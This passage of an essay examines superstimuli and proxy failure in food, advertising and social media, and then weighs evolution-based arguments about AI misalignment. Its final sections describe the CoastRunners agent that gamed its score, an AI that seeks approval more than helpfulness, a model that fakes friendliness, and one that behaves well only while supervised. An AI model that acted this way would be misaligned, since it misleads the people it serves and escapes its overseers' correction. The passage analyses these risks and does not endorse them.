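| Habit | Leave the phone in another room | Use falls | The owner fetches it |
| Social coordination | Have a whole class leave an app | Pupils lose interest in it | They still want it |
| Lack of alternatives | Offer an evening out with friends | The phone stays in a pocket | The phone wins |

The last row is closest to the bird experiments, in which the oystercatcher chose the giant egg even though its own was available. A lonely teenager on Instagram isn't choosing it over company they already have.

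Some of these tests have been done for food. Price and availability can't explain the extra 500 calories a day in Kevin Hall's first feeding trial, because the food was free and plentiful on both diets. They could still explain a good deal of overeating outside a hospital ward. In a 2022 experiment in Singapore, Pey Sze Teo and colleagues found that people ate about a quarter fewer calories at lunch when the food was harder to chew, whether or not it was ultra-processed, which supports eating speed as an explanation. Hall's early results from a second trial suggest that energy density increases overeating and that tempting combinations such as fat and sugar increase it further, so the superstimulus account may explain part of it.

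The evidence about phones is thinner. Some American students would pay to have everyone on campus quit TikTok, which fits social coordination better than a superstimulus, since an oystercatcher will sit on a giant egg regardless of what its neighbors do. But in a 2018 survey by Common Sense Media, only 32% of American teenagers said their favorite way to communicate with friends was in person, down from 49% in 2012. Texting had become about as popular. This could mean that teenagers have begun to prefer the phone to the natural alternative, or just that texting is more convenient.

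### Testing the thrifty gene hypothesis

In 1962 the geneticist James Neel asked why diabetes is common if it is so harmful. He proposed that genes that make people store fat quickly in good times had helped their ancestors survive famines, and that the same genes cause diabetes now that food is always plentiful. For decades people repeated this "thrifty gene" hypothesis largely because it was plausible, even though it makes testable predictions.

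One concerns how common such genes should be. Suppose a thrifty variant starts at a frequency p of 1% and leaves 1% more copies per generation than the ordinary version. After n generations,

p / (1 − p) = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.01ⁿ

After 480 generations, or about 12,000 years, the variant reaches 55%. After 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, practically everyone has it.

The biologist John Speakman used this kind of reasoning against Neel. If famine had favored fat for most of human history, nearly everyone should have inherited a tendency to obesity, yet many people stay lean even where food is plentiful. Speakman also pointed out that famines kill mainly small children and the old, often through disease, so being a plump adult may not have helped much. He proposes that early humans largely escaped predators, after which being fat was no longer dangerous and the genes for it drifted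 at random.

Andrew Prentice and colleagues replied that serious famines began mostly with farming, around 12,000 years ago, and that hunger also reduces fertility. After so short a time, thrifty genes would still be spreading and people would still differ, as the 55% figure illustrates. The dispute depends partly on how common famine was before farming, which is hard to establish.

Genetic data allow a more direct test. In 2016 Guanlin Wang and Speakman examined 115 variants linked to body mass index and found signs of recent positive selection at only nine. In five of those, selection had favored the leaner version. This is hard to reconcile with a general history of selection for fatness, though the methods can miss weak selection on many genes at once.

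The same year, Ryan Minster and colleagues reported a much better candidate in Samoa. A variant of the CREBRF gene makes up about a quarter of the copies there and is almost unknown in most other populations. Each copy of the variant adds about 1.4 points to body mass index. In the laboratory it made cells store more fat and use less energy, and it showed signs of positive selection. Yet Samoans who carried it were less likely to have diabetes, the disease Neel had set out to explain.

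The general hypothesis has held up poorly, but a narrower one about fat storage in one population may be true. Researchers could not have reached either conclusion by arguing only about plausibility.

### When evolutionary hypotheses succeed

Adaptationists agree with Gould and Lewontin that evolutionary explanations need to be tested, but they point out that many are. A good hypothesis predicts something nobody had thought to look for.

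Joshua New and colleagues reasoned that foragers would have benefited from remembering where the richest food was. In 2007 they led adults around a farmers' market in California, gave them food to taste at several stalls, and asked them to point toward each stall. People pointed more accurately to foods with more calories, and how much they liked the food didn't explain the difference. In 2020 Rachelle de Vries and colleagues found a similar advantage for high-calorie foods among 512 people who walked through a maze of food samples in the Netherlands.

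Price or habit alone wouldn't have led anyone to expect this result. It makes an evolved interest in calories more credible, but remembering where the brownies are is very different from being unable to stop eating them.

Hunt, Merola and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary perspectives on substance and behavioural addictions*, apply evolutionary reasoning to addiction more generally. They distinguish drugs, which chemically disrupt the brain's reward systems, from activities such as gaming and social media, which imitate things that once helped people survive and reproduce. A gamer gains skill and rank, but often nothing that helps outside the game. Their account of behavioral addictions mostly synthesizes other people's findings. Saying that an activity imitates these things is also a weaker claim than saying it exaggerates them, because a game could imitate hunting or competition without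 producing a stronger response than either.

### Which human cases qualify

High heels may be the clearest human superstimulus. In 2013, Paul Morris and colleagues recorded women walking in flat shoes and in heels, and showed viewers only moving points of light so that they couldn't see the shoes. Viewers rated the same women as more attractive in heels, which exaggerated features of a typical female walk such as short steps and hip movement. The study therefore measured a stronger response to an exaggerated version of a natural stimulus. It is less certain that the response is inherited, because viewers may have learned to find that walk glamorous. A superstimulus also needn't cause overuse, since nobody worries about addiction to watching people in heels.

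Foods that combine fat and refined carbohydrate partly meet the definition. Comparing them directly with the richest natural foods, such as honey and nuts, would help settle whether they qualify. Soda doesn't qualify on sweetness alone.

Pornography and likes don't yet meet the strict definition, because researchers haven't shown that people respond to them more strongly than to a partner or to praise from a friend. This would be fairly easy to test for likes. Researchers could give teenagers either 50 likes or a sincere compliment from a friend in the room, and see which they would work harder to get again.

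## Does commercial exploitation support arguments about AI and failed proxies?

Writers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the human taste for sweet food as a warning, but they use it to make two different arguments. In the evolution argument, AI resembles people, who came to want something other than what natural selection favored. In the company argument, AI resembles a food manufacturer or social media platform that pursues something measurable, such as sales or clicks, in ways that harm its customers.

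The two are easy to confuse because the same cookie can illustrate both. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI researcher Nate Soares used Oreos and Doritos to make the evolution argument. His point would be the same if someone had invented the Oreo by accident and given it away, but a listener who knows that tobacco companies once owned big food brands might think he was accusing the manufacturers.

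### The evolution argument

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, starts with the example of a squirrel, which probably doesn't know that hiding nuts will feed it in winter. It just wants to hide them, and squirrels with that urge survived more winters. Early humans knew nothing about nutrition either, but those who liked sweet things got more calories. People now make sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy.

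The argument has four premises:

- Natural selection favored whatever led to more surviving offspring.
- People came to want other things, such as sweetness and sex, that used to lead to offspring.
- New technology let people have those things without the offspring.
- AI training is similar enough that an AI will also come to want something its developers didn't intend, and will pursue it once it has the power to.

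If developers train an AI by rewarding answers that users approve of, an AI that tries to help people and one that tries to please them would both do well. The training therefore doesn't clearly favor the helpful one. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives an extreme example of how the two could later differ: a more powerful AI might drug people to make them express happiness.

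### The company argument

The company argument is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, illustrate it with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents one cent for each rat's tail. Soon tailless rats were running through the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

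John and colleagues call this proxy failure, and find the same pattern in many other places:

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Who or what competes | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Fewer rats | Tails | Residents | Colonial government |
| Social media | Entertainment | Clicks and viewing time | Videos and posts | The platform |
| Markets | Prosperity and well-being | Profit | Companies | The market |
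| Diet | Nutrition and health | Sweet and salty tastes | The brain's representations of foods | The person eating |

Proxies are imperfect partly because people need them quickly. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a measure used in ongoing competition can't include outcomes that nobody will know until later. A platform can detect within seconds that a user has started another video, but it may never find out whether she was glad she spent the evening watching.

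Pursuing a proxy can also do good up to a point. Suppose that watching videos for *t* minutes in an evening is worth

t − t² / 120

points to a user, compared with not watching at all.

| Minutes watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| 30 | 22.5 |
| 60 | 30 |
| 90 | 22.5 |
| 120 | 0 |
| 150 | −37.5 |

A platform that optimizes only for minutes of use makes her better off by getting her from 30 to 60. After that, each extra minute makes her worse off, and beyond 120 she would be better off without the app.

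The company argument therefore needs these premises:

- Sellers earn money from a proxy, such as sales or viewing time, and not directly from the customer's well-being.
- They are good at raising it.
- They raise it past the point where it still serves the customer.
- A powerful AI with a measurable target would do the same, but more effectively.

### What doubts about addiction and harm affect

Doubts about addiction and harm barely affect the evolution argument, which depends only on a gap between what people want and what natural selection favored. Contraception is an example of this gap. A couple who use condoms get the pleasure of sex without conceiving. They aren't addicted, no company has tricked them, and they are usually happy with the result.

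The objection that evolutionary explanations are just-so stories is slightly stronger, because it is hard to prove why people like intense sweetness. But we can see that contraception separates sex from reproduction without a detailed history of the sex drive. A critic could also say that natural selection has hardly failed, since there are more than eight billion people, but many couples who could afford six children choose to have one or two.

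Junk food is a weaker example than contraception. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* says that eating only the tastiest foods makes it harder to find a mate and have children. That may be true of an extreme diet, but contraception has surely prevented far more births than junk food has.

The company argument is much more vulnerable to the skeptical evidence. If most people can stop using a product and the average harm is small, sellers may not have pushed most customers very far past the amount of use that is best for them. In the video example, the typical user might be at 90 minutes, where she has lost some of the benefit but is still better off than without the app. John and colleagues allow for this, saying that proxy failure is often only partial. If the harm is concentrated among heavy users, the argument is stronger for them.

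### Obesity and ultra-processed food

The rise in obesity is striking evidence that something has changed how people eat. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) reports that obesity among Americans aged 20 to 74 rose from 13.4% in 1960–1962 to 40.8% in 2021–2023, and severe obesity rose from 0.9% to 10.2%.

*Ultra-processed Food Consumption in Youth and Adults* (Williams, Couch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Americans get 55% of their calories from ultra-processed food. This figure may overstate the sellers' success because the category is very broad. The largest source for adults is sandwiches, including burgers, and the top five also include bread, rolls and tortillas. Sweet baked goods, savory snacks and sweetened drinks, which better fit the idea of food engineered to be tempting, supply about 13% of adults' calories and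 15% of children's.

These are the recent trends in obesity and in the share of calories from ultra-processed food:

| | 2013–2014 | 2017–2018 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with obesity | 37.7% | 42.4% | 40.3% |
| Ultra-processed share, adults | 55.8% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| Ultra-processed share, ages 1–18 | 63.8% | 65.6% | 61.9% |

Adult obesity rose by almost five percentage points between the first two surveys, while the ultra-processed share of adults' calories hardly changed. Ultra-processed food could still have contributed, because people gain weight over many years and can eat more of it without changing its share of their calories. But the share is a poor measure of how strongly sellers influence people.

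The later fall in obesity is within the margin of error, and the fall in the ultra-processed share may be partly due to a switch from in-person to telephone interviews. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) reports a clearer decline in obesity, from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026, based on self-reported height and weight. Over part of that period, the share of adults taking GLP-1 drugs to lose weight rose from 3% to 11%, so customers may have found a way to resist.

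None of these figures isolates the effect of exploitation, because food has also become cheaper and easier to get since 1960, and more people work at desks. Kevin Hall's first feeding trial is better evidence that the food itself can change how much people eat. People in the trial ate about 500 calories a day more on an ultra-processed diet.

### Advertising

If companies could easily manipulate customers, their advertising should work well. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television advertising affected the sales of 288 brands. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by only about 1% (an elasticity of about 0.01).

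For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. Only a third of them made a profit on their advertising as a whole. Companies evidently misjudge how much they can influence people, which makes it less plausible that they can steer customers at will.

But television advertising is only one of their tools, and perhaps not the best. A television commercial can't adapt to each viewer as an Instagram feed does, and it doesn't change the product itself. The study also measured changes in advertising for existing brands, so it can't show how much less soda people would drink if nobody had ever advertised it.

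### Self-control and social media

The best estimate of how much people overuse social media comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and those participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had received no offer, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

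Other participants could set daily limits on their future use. They earned nothing for doing so, but they cut their use by about 22 minutes a day. A person with perfect self-control would have little reason to set a limit, because she could stop when she wanted to.

The economists then built a model of habit and temptation and fitted it to these results. They estimated that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. The exact figure depends on the model, but the limits people set for themselves are good evidence that many use these apps more than they would like.

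In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the same economists say digital addiction drives about a third of social media use. They use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit and poor self-control, which is much broader than the clinical meaning.

The companies are also not necessarily responsible for all of the 31%. People stayed up too late watching television even when every viewer got the same program. Researchers could measure how much the companies add by randomly assigning people to versions of an app with or without endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, then comparing the two groups' unwanted use.

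### Users who want the product to disappear

Sellers can also profit from customers who have perfect self-control but would be worse off if they left on their own. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month while other students stayed on it. By the standard economic measure, a month of TikTok was therefore worth an average of $59 to them.

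But in the study's 2023 version, the average TikTok user would have paid $28 for everyone on campus, including herself, to quit. She stays on the app mainly to avoid being left out, because quitting alone would leave her $59 worse off than she is now and $87 worse off than if everyone quit.

When Bursztyn and colleagues included the harm to people who don't use the apps, they found that TikTok and Instagram both made students worse off overall. This supports the company argument whether or not the apps are addictive, because heavy use isn't evidence that users are better off, even if they could stop at any time.

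The study is weaker evidence of deliberate exploitation, because a product can become a trap just by becoming popular, whether or not its maker planned it. The economists give luxury brands as another example, since people may buy them to avoid looking low in status. The students also made their choices when nearly everyone on their campuses used the apps, and they might have felt differently after a year without them.

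### Would a stronger optimizer do more harm?

An optimizer is anything that pushes a measure as high as it can. Companies may do limited harm because they are fairly weak optimizers, and a more capable AI might not have the same limits. John and colleagues say that a proxy moves away from its goal when nothing counteracts the pressure on it. Companies face plenty of counteracting forces, since customers can switch to a rival, take an appetite drug or delete an app, and a state can sue.

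In the video example, suppose that homework, parents and rival apps keep the user at 90 minutes, where the harm is modest. A stronger optimizer that got the user to 150 minutes would do a great deal of harm. Modest harm from companies therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the harm a stronger optimizer could do.

This reply makes the company argument harder to refute, but it also weakens companies as evidence. If weak exploitation by companies wouldn't count against the danger from AI, strong exploitation can't be strong evidence for it. The limited success of large platforms is also some evidence that people are hard to manipulate, because these platforms have thousands of engineers and can test small changes on millions of users.

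The same restraints may or may not work on AI. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024) argues that proxies fail less when competitors are varied and keep changing. If many AI systems competed and people could easily replace them, a system that pursued a bad proxy might lose out to a better system. Competition would not help if customers judged all the systems by the same bad proxy, or if one system became powerful enough to disable the others, whereas no snack company has ever been able to disable its regulators.

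A more capable optimizer might also rely less on proxies. A platform could ask users a week later whether they were glad they had watched a video, and an AI could predict their answers without asking. But it would use that knowledge to help them only if it cared about their well-being, and the evolution argument is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Is training an AI like evolution?

Developers train most AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks gradient descent is too different from natural selection for us to learn much from the evolution argument.

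In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't directly reward them for caring about it. They also never encountered ice cream, so they couldn't evolve a resistance to it. AI developers can expose a model to the equivalent of ice cream during training and correct the model if it goes wrong. Models also learn about human values from the text they train on.

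Natural selection also loses most of what each creature learns, because that knowledge dies with the creature. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities leaped once people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors. Gradient descent already keeps what a model has learned, so on this view there is no reason to expect the same sudden leap from AI.

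Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argues that genes can't refer directly to ideas a person learns later, such as "nutrition". Genes can only build things like taste buds and a reward system, through which the person learns what to value. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about taste buds. But Turner and Pope conclude that AI training is more like a person's learning than like evolution. A child who eats ice cream, enjoys it and wants more has learned to want exactly what her brain rewarded.

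Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the processes differ, but think the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on their book's website, compares how much information each process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1, a 2024 AI model, has 405 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, which take up more than 1,000 times as much space.

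They argue that natural selection had too little room to give people complete instructions for faking friendship, so it was simpler to make some people genuinely friendly. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate patterns of friendly behavior, so it can produce a model that acts friendly without being friendly. They add that a model can understand human values without sharing them, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

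This is a good answer to the claim that understanding human values is enough. But it also weakens the evolution argument, because the more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less we can infer from human tastes about what an AI will want. The worry about an AI that seeks approval depends on whether training can distinguish helping people from pleasing them, not on evolution.

The main disagreement is about situations that training didn't cover. Pope is right that developers can correct a model when they see it go wrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about temptations that arise only when an AI has far more power than it had in training, and developers may not be able to simulate those convincingly.

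*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to animal breeding, in which people choose the traits they want and watch the results. In one respect this fits AI training better than natural selection does, because no one supervises natural selection. Breeders who keep only gentle dogs usually get gentle puppies, but breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs also got pugs that struggle to breathe. Dogs also aren't clever enough to behave well only while the breeder is watching, as an AI might.

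A breeder can also learn things by observation that can't be deduced from the theory of evolution. Robin Hanson's review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream. That is true for someone who knew only that natural selection favors reproduction, but anyone who had watched people raid beehives for honey could have made a fairly good guess. Developers can likewise watch what their models do, though a model's behavior under supervision may be a poor guide to what it would do with more power.

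Researchers have also seen AI systems exploit flawed measures of success, a behavior they call reward hacking, so the argument doesn't depend only on an analogy with evolution or companies. In 2016 OpenAI described an AI it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The AI learned to circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.
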